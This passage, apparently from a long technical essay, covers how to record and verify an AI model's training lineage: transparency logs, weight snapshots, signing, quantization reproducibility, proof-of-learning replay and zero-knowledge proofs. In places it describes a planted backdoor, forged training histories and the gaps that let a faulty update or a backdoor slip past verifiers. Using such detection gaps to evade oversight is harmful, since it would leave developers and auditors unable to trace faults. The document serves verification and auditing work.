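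Ayer estimates that three precautions would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A log should issue a receipt only after it has signed and stored a head that covers the certificate. It should keep its data in numbered files that never change, since a log never needs to edit or delete anything. And its software should catch configuration mistakes, such as two programs writing to the same log. Let's Encrypt (2025) has moved to logs made of unchanging files, each holding 256 entries or hashes. All three precautions would suit a model log. For S3, the equivalent of delaying the receipt would be to keep the model out of service until the developer has stored a signed head that covers U3's entry.

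### Would a laboratory's log survive as well?

This had little effect on web users, mainly because no certificate depends on a single log. When Yeti 2022 failed, Chrome and Apple required receipts from two to five logs, depending on how long the certificate was valid. At least one receipt had to come from a log still in good standing when the browser checked, while the others only had to come from logs that were in good standing when they issued the receipts. Certificates with receipts from Yeti 2022 therefore kept working.

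A laboratory that keeps a single log of its models has no such backup. It could easily get one by sending the hash of each entry to two or three logs that other organisations run. If a bit then flipped in one log, the laboratory could still use the others to prove that U3's entry existed and hadn't changed.

Certificate logs are also split by date. According to SSLMate, the company that Ayer founded, each log usually takes only certificates that expire within a particular six-month period. Sectigo's Sabre 2025h1 covers the first half of 2025. A fault affects only one log, and hardly anyone needs that log once all its certificates have expired. A laboratory can also start a new log every year, but S8 will still depend on S3. Someone who investigates S8 in 2029 will need the record of U3, however old the log that holds it.

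Browser makers write and enforce the rules for retiring a log, and they don't have to decide whether an operator was careless, unlucky or dishonest. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explains that Chrome can't tell accidental misbehaviour from intentional. Chrome's policy allows for this by requiring several receipts. A laboratory that finds a wrong hash in its own log has to judge its own conduct, unless it has agreed in advance that an outsider will.

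Starting again is also harder for a laboratory. If a certificate loses its valid receipts, the issuer can replace it with a new one, and the website keeps working as before. A laboratory can enter S0 to S8 in a new log, but this would prove only that the files existed on the day of re-entry, not that the committee approved S3 before launch. To prove the approval, an investigator would still need the old log and the heads that witnesses saved before the damage.

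Spare copies are the hardest thing to reproduce. Certificates are public, so anyone with enough disk space can keep a mirror. When Roos (2026) announced in *Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 shutdown* that DigiCert would switch both logs off on 19 January, volunteers had already archived one of them, and they finished the other a week before the deadline. A laboratory is unlikely to let volunteers download its internal test reports, let alone its weights. A witness that holds only heads could show that U3's entry had changed but couldn't supply the original. The laboratory could easily solve this for entries by leaving an encrypted copy with an outside party. Snapshots take up far more space, so spare copies are harder to keep.

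## Weight snapshots and the records that link them

The software can't run a spare copy of S3 from the weights alone. It also needs the configuration, which gives the number and size of the model's layers, and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The weights include a table with one row for each of those numbers. If an engineer loads S3 with another model's tokenizer, the software may look up the row for "giraffe" when the text says "mortgage", and the model will write nonsense. A mismatch is harder to notice in the template that chat models use to mark where each speaker's turn begins. S3 with the template from S6 may answer fluently but differently from how it answered in March.

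The same problem arises with other stored parts. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (Bochkov, 2026) describes a system in which a language model loads separately built memory files. The system records each file's exact version and checksum, but Bochkov warns that an unchanged file may still stop working if someone replaces the encoder that produced it.

### Enough to run, or enough to resume

Continuing the training that produced S3 requires more saved information than running S3 does. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the part of the training program that applies the corrections), keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next step. A developer who stops halfway through U3 and wants to carry on exactly as before must store these averages along with the weights, the position in the training data, and the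 state of the random number generators, which affect things such as the order of the examples. Training can still continue from the weights alone, but it will end at different weights.

The averages take up most of the space. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights next to the 16-bit copy they calculate with, because a very small correction can vanish when the program rounds it to 16 bits. For a model with 70 billion weights, the storage comes to:

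| Part of the snapshot | Bytes per weight | One snapshot | One a day for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | 12.6 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB | 25.2 TB |
| Two running averages | 8 | 560 GB | 50.4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB | 88.2 TB |

The tokenizer, configuration, data position and random seeds add almost nothing to a snapshot's size. As a rough check on the first row, NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a Llama 3.1 model that takes up 131.43 GB. That is about the size of 70 billion 16-bit weights if the catalogue counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.

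Even 88 terabytes fits on a handful of large hard disks, so a developer with one new version a day has little excuse for keeping none of them. At Cursor's fastest pace of about 1,750 versions a year, a model of this size would need 245 terabytes for the 16-bit weights alone and about 1.7 petabytes for full snapshots. But the developer rarely needs full snapshots. A new fine-tuning run often starts with fresh averages, and then U4 takes only the weights from S3. The full 980 gigabytes matter for mid-run snapshots, from which someone may later want to resume training, for instance to check it by replay.

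### Storing only what changed

Developers can save more space by storing one snapshot in full and each later one as its difference from the parent. The software compares S1 with S0 bit by bit, records which bits changed, and compresses the result. Subtracting the weights as ordinary numbers is riskier, because rounding can leave the rebuilt weights slightly different from the originals, and then their hash won't match. Storing differences saves a lot of space when training changed only a small part of the model, but may save little if every weight changed slightly.

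To load S8, the software starts from S0 and applies all eight differences in order. If the file for U3 is unreadable, the software can't rebuild S3 or anything after it, including B2 if the developer stored that as a difference from S5. S0, S1, S2 and B1 are unaffected. The developer loses the later weights, apart from any copy still running on a server, whereas a damaged entry in a hash chain spoils only the proof of what came later. A file that is readable but wrong can do more harm, because the software will rebuild S3 through S8 incorrectly, without an error message, unless it checks their hashes.

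Long chains are fragile even when the individual files are reliable. Suppose each difference has a 0.1 percent chance of becoming unreadable, independently of the others. A snapshot 500 links from the full copy needs all 500 of them:

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

The developer therefore has about a 39 percent chance of losing it. With a full copy every 50 links, no snapshot depends on more than 50 files, namely one full copy and up to 49 differences. If full copies fail as rarely as differences do, the chance of recovering any given snapshot is at least

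$$0.999^{50} \approx 0.951$$

This takes little storage. If each difference takes 1.4 gigabytes, or 1 percent of a full copy, the chain takes about 0.84 terabytes with one full copy and 2.2 terabytes with one every 50 links. Storing every snapshot in full would take 70 terabytes. Keeping a second copy of each file in the original chain would take only 1.7 terabytes and raise the chance of recovering the last snapshot to 99.95 percent, but only if the two copies fail independently. If a bug writes a wrong difference, both copies will contain the same error, and the developer will need a later full copy, taken from the running model, to limit the damage.

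Full copies have another benefit if the differences are bitwise, because software can apply those backwards too. If a developer has full copies of both S0 and S8 but loses the file for U3, they can still rebuild S1 and S2 by working forwards from S0, and S7 down to S3 by working backwards from S8, so no snapshot is lost.

### Hashes and signatures

Users can confirm that a rebuilt or downloaded snapshot is the right one by comparing hashes. A hash of the weights file alone would miss a changed tokenizer, so it's better to cover all the parts together. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, has published a standard format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The signing program lists every file in the bundle with its hash, then signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature goes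 into a separate file, so the model's files don't change. If someone swaps the tokenizer in S3, verification fails even though the weights are intact.

A company can sign with its own certificate, with a plain pair of keys, or through Sigstore, a system that ties each signature to the signer's login at an existing identity provider so that nobody has to guard a key for years. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore's keys are short-lived and that verification goes through a public transparency log called Rekor, and it credits this design with making keys much easier to manage. As with web certificates, a public log also gives a developer the chance to spot a signature that someone else made in its name.

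Adoption of model signing is still patchy. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. Google worked with its model-sharing site Kaggle on signing models automatically at upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, but OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the result as an experiment and a prototype. Microsoft and NVIDIA have since advised companies to list any unsigned model they use as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, which suggests that most models still lack signatures.

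Under the same guidance, companies should establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. The order matters because a user's ordinary tests could easily miss a small malicious change. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu recently planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. Such a change would alter the file's hash, and anyone with the original publisher's signature could detect the difference.

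A signature shows who published a set of files and that nobody has altered them since, but not what the publisher made them from. OMS has room for annotations that could hold the training data sources and the model version, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues still listed support for them as future work.

### The copy that people actually run

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized copy, usually made by someone other than the developer. The copy has a different hash from the original because its bytes differ, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but a dishonest person could also sign a copy that contains a backdoor.

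The best check is to quantize the signed original again and compare the hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured how often publishers supply enough information to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common file format for quantized models, 198 had usable files. None of these recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization. The source material was available for 148, and 19 stated which release of the quantization software the publisher had used, but none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, for which GGUF has no fields.

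Such details matter because quantization software divides the weights into blocks and searches for the scaling factor that loses the least information in each block. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition so that the processor rounds once instead of twice, which can change the factor the search selects. If it does, the two copies will have different hashes even though they may behave almost identically.

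The score of 0 out of 198 is due more to poor records than to the task being impossible. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files of the kind they tested first from the published information alone. When they added the compiler's rounding setting and, for some models, a list of how the publisher had quantized each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on ARM. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06 percent. However, recomputing the calibration statistics that guide the search didn't give a match, so publishers have to supply that file themselves.

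### What a lineage record contains

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat than quantization, but the record needs much the same information. A good lineage record for B2 might look like this:

```
model         B2, with the hash of its file list
parent        S5, with the hash of its file list
relation      fine-tuned from
data          support transcripts, version 4, with hash
code          training program, version and hash
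settings      learning rate, number of steps, random seeds
environment   hardware, libraries, compiler settings
made by       training cluster 2, 14 June
approved by   release committee, with the scope of its review
signature     covers everything above
```

Software developers already have formats for most of this. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what a record of a software build should contain. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, that includes the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the hashes of everything the build depended on. SLSA records use another format, in-toto, for the statement. As *Sentry* (2025) describes it, an in-toto statement lists the finished files with their hashes and is wrapped in a signed envelope. For B2, the record would list the hash of S5 among the dependencies.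 The committee could sign its approval as a separate statement about the same hash.

As with dataset hashes, it's safer for the training software to record the parent's hash as it loads the file, because an engineer who types "S5" from memory can get it wrong.

Customers are more likely to receive an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 counterparts published guidance on these lists on 12 May 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts the entries into seven groups: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Model entries include a name, version, producer, date and hash, and dataset entries include a hash and origin.

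The guidance is much vaguer about parent models. A model's predecessor appears only as an example of what the free-text description might include, so "fine-tuned from our spring model" would be enough. Another field can state that one component derives largely from another. That is closer to what an investigator needs, but the field need not include the parent's hash. No field records who approved the model. The guidance is voluntary, and its minimum elements are meant as a first step.

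The law firm Foley considers standards for such lists immature and advises buyers to require an update whenever the vendor retrains the model. It also warns that a vendor's own word may not be enough in serious litigation or a forensic investigation. A developer that releases a version every five hours could not realistically update the list by hand, so the training software would have to do it.

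Many publicly available models have incomplete lineage records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 29.6 percent named a base model and 7.1 percent named any training datasets. Developers trained some of the models from scratch, so those had no base model to name, but every trained model has training data. Tracing a model to its original can also require more than one correct record. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7 percent of downloads went to models at least two derivations from an original.

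### More than one parent

A record with room for one parent works for S0 to S8 but fails for merged models. Suppose an engineer averages the weights of B1 and B2 to make model M. If the record for M lists only B1, M appears to descend from S2 alone, and nobody will connect it with U3. A complete record would list both parents and how much each contributed.

Other models can shape a new one without passing on any weights. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a model's history as a graph that includes the models that wrote its training text, scored its answers during training, or taught it through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The publisher's name can be a poor guide to this history. Of 46 NVIDIA Nemotron models that Chang and colleagues examined, 27 started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, nine from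 Meta's Llama and ten from NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training data, so even a Nemotron model built on NVIDIA's own weights may have been trained on Qwen's output.

Whether to call such a model a descendant depends on the purpose. Cisco, the networking company, says two models share provenance only if a chain of weight derivation connects them, and counts formal distillation and quantization as links in that chain. Shared training data or architecture doesn't count. Chang and colleagues, who use the same definition, add that training on another model's text isn't enough by itself. Under that rule, D probably has no provenance link to S6. The rule makes sense for licence disputes, where a broader one would lead to too many people being accused, but it's too narrow for tracing faults. The simplest solution is to record every link with its type, such as "fine-tuned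 from", "merged from" or "trained on text from", so that a lawyer and a safety engineer can follow different links in the same graph.

### A wrong parent for B2

Suppose the record for B2 lists S2 as its parent instead of S5, perhaps because an engineer copied the record for B1 and forgot to change that line. The hash for S2 is still correct, the record's signature is valid, and the log containing it passes every consistency check.

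When the developer discovers that U3 was faulty, it searches the lineage graph for everything made from S3. The search returns S4 to S8, and D if somebody recorded that link. It doesn't return B2 because, according to the record, B2's branch left the main line before U3. The developer tells the customers who use S8 about the fault, but keeps B2 in service and doesn't notify its users.

This kind of mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because it affects the search only when the fault lies in U3, U4 or U5. If the fault had been in U1 or U2, the search would have found B2 anyway, since both updates are in the ancestry of S2 as well as S5. The mistake would also mislead anyone who tried to remove the fault from B2 by repeating its fine-tuning on a sound parent, because they would think B2 already had one.

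If a model's record doesn't name its parent, nobody can use that record to trace the model back to earlier updates. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable, 136 had at least one fine-tuned child, with 419 children in all. Publishers name a base model for fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face, so if those counts rely on declared parents, the true numbers are probably higher. Users had also built 1,239 of the site's hosted web applications with flagged models. If one of those applications runs an undeclared child, a warning sent to the parent's users won't reach the application's developers.

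### Looking for kinship in the weights

Someone who doubts a lineage record can check it by comparing the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so a child model stays much closer to its parent than two separately trained models are to each other. In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a tool based on this idea. It works on any transformer, the standard design for language models, as long as the weights are available.

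The tool first compares the two models' configurations, and if the architectures are identical, it can class the models as related immediately. Otherwise it compares the weights in five ways. It checks whether tokens have the same positions relative to each other in the embedding table, which holds a row of weights for each token, and whether the rows have similar magnitudes. It compares the normalization layers, a small set of weights that fine-tuning barely changes, and how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. It also correlates a sample of matching weights directly, and the result should be almost zero for independently trained models. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for calling two models related.

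The first step is hard to reconcile with Cisco's definition of provenance, which excludes shared architecture. Cisco points out that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks. Anyone using the tool to test a disputed record should look at the score for the weights.

Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it got four wrong. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1 percent (the share of reported matches that were real) and a recall of 94.6 percent (the share of related pairs that the tool found), which correspond to about three missed pairs and one false match. The tool recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half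 the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary. Such changes are a good explanation for the missed pairs but an odd one for the false match, because those two models were unrelated.

The precision would also be lower in a realistic search. Half of Cisco's test pairs were related, whereas someone looking for an unknown model's parent would compare it with many unrelated models. The test produced one false match in 56 unrelated pairs, or about 1.8 percent. At that rate, a search through Cisco's database of about 150 base models would produce two or three false candidates, although a rate based on a single error is very uncertain.

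Chang and colleagues, some of whom work at Cisco, applied the weight comparison to the Nemotron family. For each of 22 Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 20.9 percent of these neighbours, compared with 12.0 percent of the catalogue. For Nemotron models based on Llama, the share was zero. A method that compares behaviour instead of weights ranked the groups in the same order. The results agree with NVIDIA's documentation on average but are weak evidence about any single model, and the researchers treat similarity as evidence of ancestry rather than proof. Shared data or a shared teacher can also make models similar.

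Outsiders often can't compare models' weights. With a product such as Composer 2, they can only send questions and study the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* describes a statistical test for such cases, which checks whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, the test had a precision of 90 to 95 percent and missed 10 to 20 percent of the derived models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the main commercial products.

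None of these tests would easily expose the wrong record for B2. B2 resembles both S2 and S5 because all three belong to the same family, so a comparison that finds two of them related would seem to confirm the false entry. A similarity score also can't show which of two models is the parent.

The developer can do better because it has the other snapshots. B2 differs from S5 only by its own fine-tuning, but it differs from S2 by U3, U4 and U5 as well. The developer can measure the distance between B2's weights and those of each snapshot, which should be smallest for S5 unless the fine-tuning undid the earlier updates. This takes one pass through nine files of 140 gigabytes each, which is little enough work to repeat for every new branch. The comparison won't work for D if D started from unrelated weights, so the developer needs a written record to link D to S6.

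### Links that software can follow

Even a correct lineage record isn't much help if it's only a sentence on a web page. After a fault at U3, an engineer needs to be able to enter the hash of S3 and get back its descendants, where they are running, and the last sound snapshot that still loads.

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory. They treat where stored information came from and whether anyone can undo its effects as separate questions. They call rollback "the rarest capability" and warn that a deleted record can survive in material the agent derived from it. Weights have the same problem. If the developer deletes a withdrawn dataset that it used for U3, the training on that data still affects S3 to S8 and B2, and only the lineage links show where those effects are.

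Those links should therefore be in a database that engineers can search by hash, and the software that deletes old snapshots should check it first. S2 may still be needed after S8 is in service. If U3 later turns out to be faulty, S2 is the newest snapshot without the fault, and if its 140 gigabytes of weights have been deleted to save space, a lineage record can't replace them.

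## Checking a recorded training history by running parts of it again

A developer that has kept S2 can also use it to test the record of U3 by loading S2, applying U3 again exactly as the log describes, and comparing the result with the stored S3. This test, called replay, can expose a false record that passes every hash and signature check. For example, if the log entry names version 2 of the dataset but the original run read version 3, replaying the update with version 2 will produce weights that differ from S3.

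The engineer needs the data, program and settings listed in S3's lineage record, plus the optimizer's averages if U3 didn't start with fresh ones. Replay can also reveal a missing entry. If nobody logged U3 or stored S3, the history appears to go from S2 to S4 through U4 alone, and rerunning U4 from S2 won't produce S4.

However, a faulty update can still pass a replay check. If OpenAI had replayed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it would have got the same flattering model. Replay also can't check parts of an entry that had no effect on the weights, such as a safety score that someone changed from 71 to 91. To check that score, somebody has to run the safety test on S3 again.

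### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned replay into a formal procedure, mainly to settle disputes over stolen models. The theory is that whoever trained a model can produce its training history, which a thief with only the final weights can't do.

The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples. Together these form a proof of the training history. A verifier first examines the starting weights. If the trainer claims they were random, the verifier runs a statistical test to check whether they look random. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, as do any models it was built from. The verifier keeps a list of proofs that have passed and doesn't check them again, so if it passed U3 by mistake, it would rely on that result when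 checking S8.

Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring snapshots. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), it picks the pairs with the largest movements and repeats the training between them. A pair passes if the new weights end up within a set distance of the later snapshot. This tolerance has to be larger than the error in an honest rerun but smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. Jia and colleagues divide the error by the second distance, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is what you'd expect from unrelated models.

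They got these results for ResNet-20, a small image classifier:

| What the verifier reran | Error |
|---|---|
| A single step | 0.001 |
| The whole run of 78,000 steps | 0.955 |
| The whole run, using the software's deterministic mode | 0.569 |

Faithfully rerunning the whole history therefore produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The deterministic mode, which removes some sources of randomness, was much slower and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. It didn't reduce the error at all for ResNet-50, a larger model.

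### Why honest reruns drift apart

The main cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

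A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order of additions depends on the chip. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the work differently on each. Memory delays can also change the order. Two GPU models can therefore produce different weights from the same data, software and random seed.

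The differences are tiny at first, but each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so they can grow. Jia and colleagues prove that if each step adds independent noise, the entropy of the training process, a measure of its uncertainty, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible training paths therefore grows exponentially.

### Starting again at each snapshot

The verifier can stop errors from building up by starting each segment from the stored snapshot. A rerun of U4 begins from the developer's S3 rather than the verifier's slightly different copy, so the error from rerunning U3 doesn't carry over. With ResNet-20, one snapshot per epoch (390 steps) was enough to keep the error well below that of a full rerun, and many developers already save that often.

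The disadvantage is that each snapshot in the middle of a history belongs to two segments. If the file for snapshot S3 is wrong, the check of update U3 will fail because its rerun doesn't end at the stored weights, and the check of U4 will fail because its rerun starts from the wrong weights, though the log entries for both updates may be accurate. The check of U5 will pass, since it runs from S4 to S5.

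A wrong dataset label in U3's entry would make only U3 fail, so failures in both U3 and U4 suggest that the S3 snapshot is bad, though two false entries could also cause them. To check, the engineer can start from S2 and run U3 and then U4 without loading S3. If the result is close to S4, the entries are probably right and the S3 file is wrong.

A fixed tolerance causes trouble late in training, when the corrections are small. A whole segment may then move the weights by less than the tolerance, and a trainer who did nothing would pass. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, instead compare the error with the distance that the weights moved:

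$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the stored snapshots at the start and end of the segment, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's result. If the weights moved 10 units during the segment and $\hat{W}_i$ is 0.2 units from $W_i$, the error is about 0.02. If the weights moved only 0.2 units, the same difference gives an error of about 1, and the segment fails.

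### How many segments to check

A developer could probably afford to replay all of U1 to U8 if each was a short fine-tuning run. For a long training run, a verifier can check only a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier picks 100 at random, which takes about 10 percent of the original computing. One wrong snapshot creates two bad segments, and the chance of picking at least one of them is

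$$1 - \frac{900}{1000} \times \frac{899}{999} \approx 0.19$$

With ten bad segments, the chance rises to about 65 percent. So sampling is useful against a trainer who faked much of the history, but it is likely to miss a single bad update. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the one wrong snapshot, the verifier would have to check 777 of the 1,000 segments.

These figures assume that the trainer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to ensure this. After each epoch, the trainer publishes a single hash covering all of that epoch's snapshots. The choice of segments then depends on a random value that didn't exist when the trainer published the hash, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The trainer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest, which saves a lot of storage. But an investigator who becomes suspicious of a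 different segment two years later won't be able to replay it.

### Forged histories

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a training history would take at least as much computing as training the model. Other researchers then found ways to forge one with less. Jia and the same six colleagues, joined by Congyu Fang, later published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), from which Choi and colleagues took their relative error measure. According to Srivastava and colleagues, forgery is possible because hardware noise makes even honest reruns differ slightly, so a check has to tolerate small differences, and some forgeries can fall within that tolerance.

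A developer that wants to hide U3 is also a more difficult opponent than a thief, because it knows the true history and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to make a false one look right. Choi and colleagues designed their tests for this kind of opponent.

One of their tests relies on a model's tendency to briefly memorize its training data. The verifier takes examples the trainer claims to have used in a segment and measures how much better the model predicts them than comparable text it has never seen. This advantage should jump at the snapshot just after the segment and fade later. In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the researchers saw this pattern in genuine histories but not where they had inserted snapshots that no training had produced. The test also detected segments in which the trainer had skipped some of the declared data.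 It needs only about 1 percent of the examples, and the researchers estimate that their new tests take 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training.

The trainer also has to compute the random seed from hashes of the whole dataset, and this seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example would produce a completely different order, which makes it very hard to find a second dataset that fits the same snapshots.

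Rerunning a segment can reveal undeclared data, which the memory test can't find because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. In the GPT-2 experiments, this revealed computer code that the researchers had secretly added, equal to 5 percent of the segment's data. But Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect a planted backdoor.

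The fixed order doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, because the model produces some of its training data during training and nobody can hash that data in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers now use reinforcement learning for many of their updates, including Cursor's updates to Composer.

None of these tests would uncover a training run that the developer never disclosed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had earlier proposed using the chips to find such runs. Software built into each chip would pause the chip at random times, about once every ten days, and record a hash of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random selection of chips and ask the developer for a training history that accounts for each hash. They would rerun only some segments of that history, because rerunning all of it would take as much computing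 as the original training.

Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million such chips, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations within a month. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. However, many chips already sold lack the security features the scheme needs. The scheme also isn't meant for small training runs, so it could easily miss a brief fine-tuning update like U3.

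### Searching for the first disagreement

Srivastava and colleagues considered a customer who pays another company to train a model and then suspects that something went wrong. An auditor repeats the entire run, and the auditor and the company each put the hashes of their snapshots in a Merkle tree. If the top hashes match, the audit ends. Otherwise, they search for the first place where their records differ.

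For the line from S1 to S8, they would first compare their hashes covering S1 to S4. If those differ, they compare the hashes covering S1 and S2. If those match, the first disagreement must be at S3 or S4, and a third comparison shows that it's at S3. The dispute is then only about U3, so a judge can rerun U3 from the agreed S2 to see who is right. A history with 1,000 snapshots would need about ten comparisons. The judge needs far less computing power than the auditor, who has to repeat the whole run.

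This check works only if honest reruns give identical weights, because even a tiny rounding difference changes the hash. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer and the auditor calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most differences between chips. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and the other down. The trainer logs its rounding choices, and the auditor copies them in these cases.

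The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The method did not yet work for training spread across many machines, which is how developers train large models.

### Training that repeats to the last bit

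The largest of these demonstrations comes from Gensyn, a company that wants to spread AI training across computers with many different owners. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose training anyone can repeat exactly, even on a different kind of chip. The training software performs every sum in a fixed order and follows the same rounding rules on every chip. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position, because different chips' generators give different numbers for the same seed. The order of the training data stays the same however many GPUs are used.

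Gensyn published a hash for each of the run's 80,957 steps and a full snapshot every 100 steps. A volunteer can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check whether every bit matches. Because the match must be exact, the check would expose even one undeclared training example if it changed the weights.

But a faulty step can be caught this way only if someone replays it. Gensyn wants many volunteers to cover the run between them. If they picked steps at random, covering every step would take about 960,000 checks on average, so assigning the steps would be much better. Until someone has checked a step, outsiders have to trust Gensyn that it is correct.

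Exact repeatability also slowed training. On six machines with eight GPUs each, ordinary optimized software processed 1.14 million tokens (pieces of text) per second, while Gensyn's processed 217,000. The company therefore estimates that reproducibility makes training about five times slower, but this leaves out hashing. The actual run hashed at every step, which reduced the speed to 169,000 tokens per second and made it 6.7 times slower than the ordinary software. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of the slowdown from hashing by doing that work on the GPUs. Partly because training was slow, Gensyn trained its model on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and its model did worse on benchmarks.

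It's easier to repeat a run on the same kind of hardware. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it made its training deterministic from end to end with "minimal performance overhead". It did this mainly to help engineers find bugs and keep the model's behaviour consistent. A regulator would probably need the same chips to check such a run. In a smaller test, *ZOCheck* (2026) interrupted a fine-tuning run three times and resumed it from saved states. After every step, the hash of all the weights matched that of an uninterrupted run.

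Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the text the model generates during training must also come out exactly the same. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one method for this reduced speed by about 61.5 percent, and a later version by about 34 percent. The later version's developers then extended it to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. This makes it possible to check updates like Composer's, provided the model's developer also keeps the users' reactions and any other outside data that went into them.

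### Proofs that don't require a rerun

A verifier who replays training usually has to see the weights and data. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this. The developer publishes hash-like commitments to the weights and data, then produces a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly. An auditor can check the proof quickly without repeating the calculation or seeing the weights and data. But the training procedure usually remains visible. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof or the program that checks it essentially contains the procedure, which may be a trade secret.

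Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for a network with 10 million weights. Their own method took six seconds per step for a similar task, including the audit. The 2025 *Framework* paper reports that another system, zkDL, can prove a step in under a second for a different network of about the same size. But a trillion-weight model is 100,000 times larger and takes many steps to train.

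*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the work of producing a proof. If the developer trains only a small adapter, the proof covers far fewer changes. The developer can also leave the training steps out of the proof and show only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The work then doesn't depend on how long training took.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes the second approach for language models. It calls the result a proof of training, but any model with the same score could pass, so the proof wouldn't show that S3 came from S2 or that U3 used the declared data. The proof could be more useful for the disputed safety score. If the test has fixed questions and a scoring rule that the proof system can handle, the developer could prove whether S3 scores 71 or 91 without giving anyone the weights.

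## How a faulty update carries into later weights

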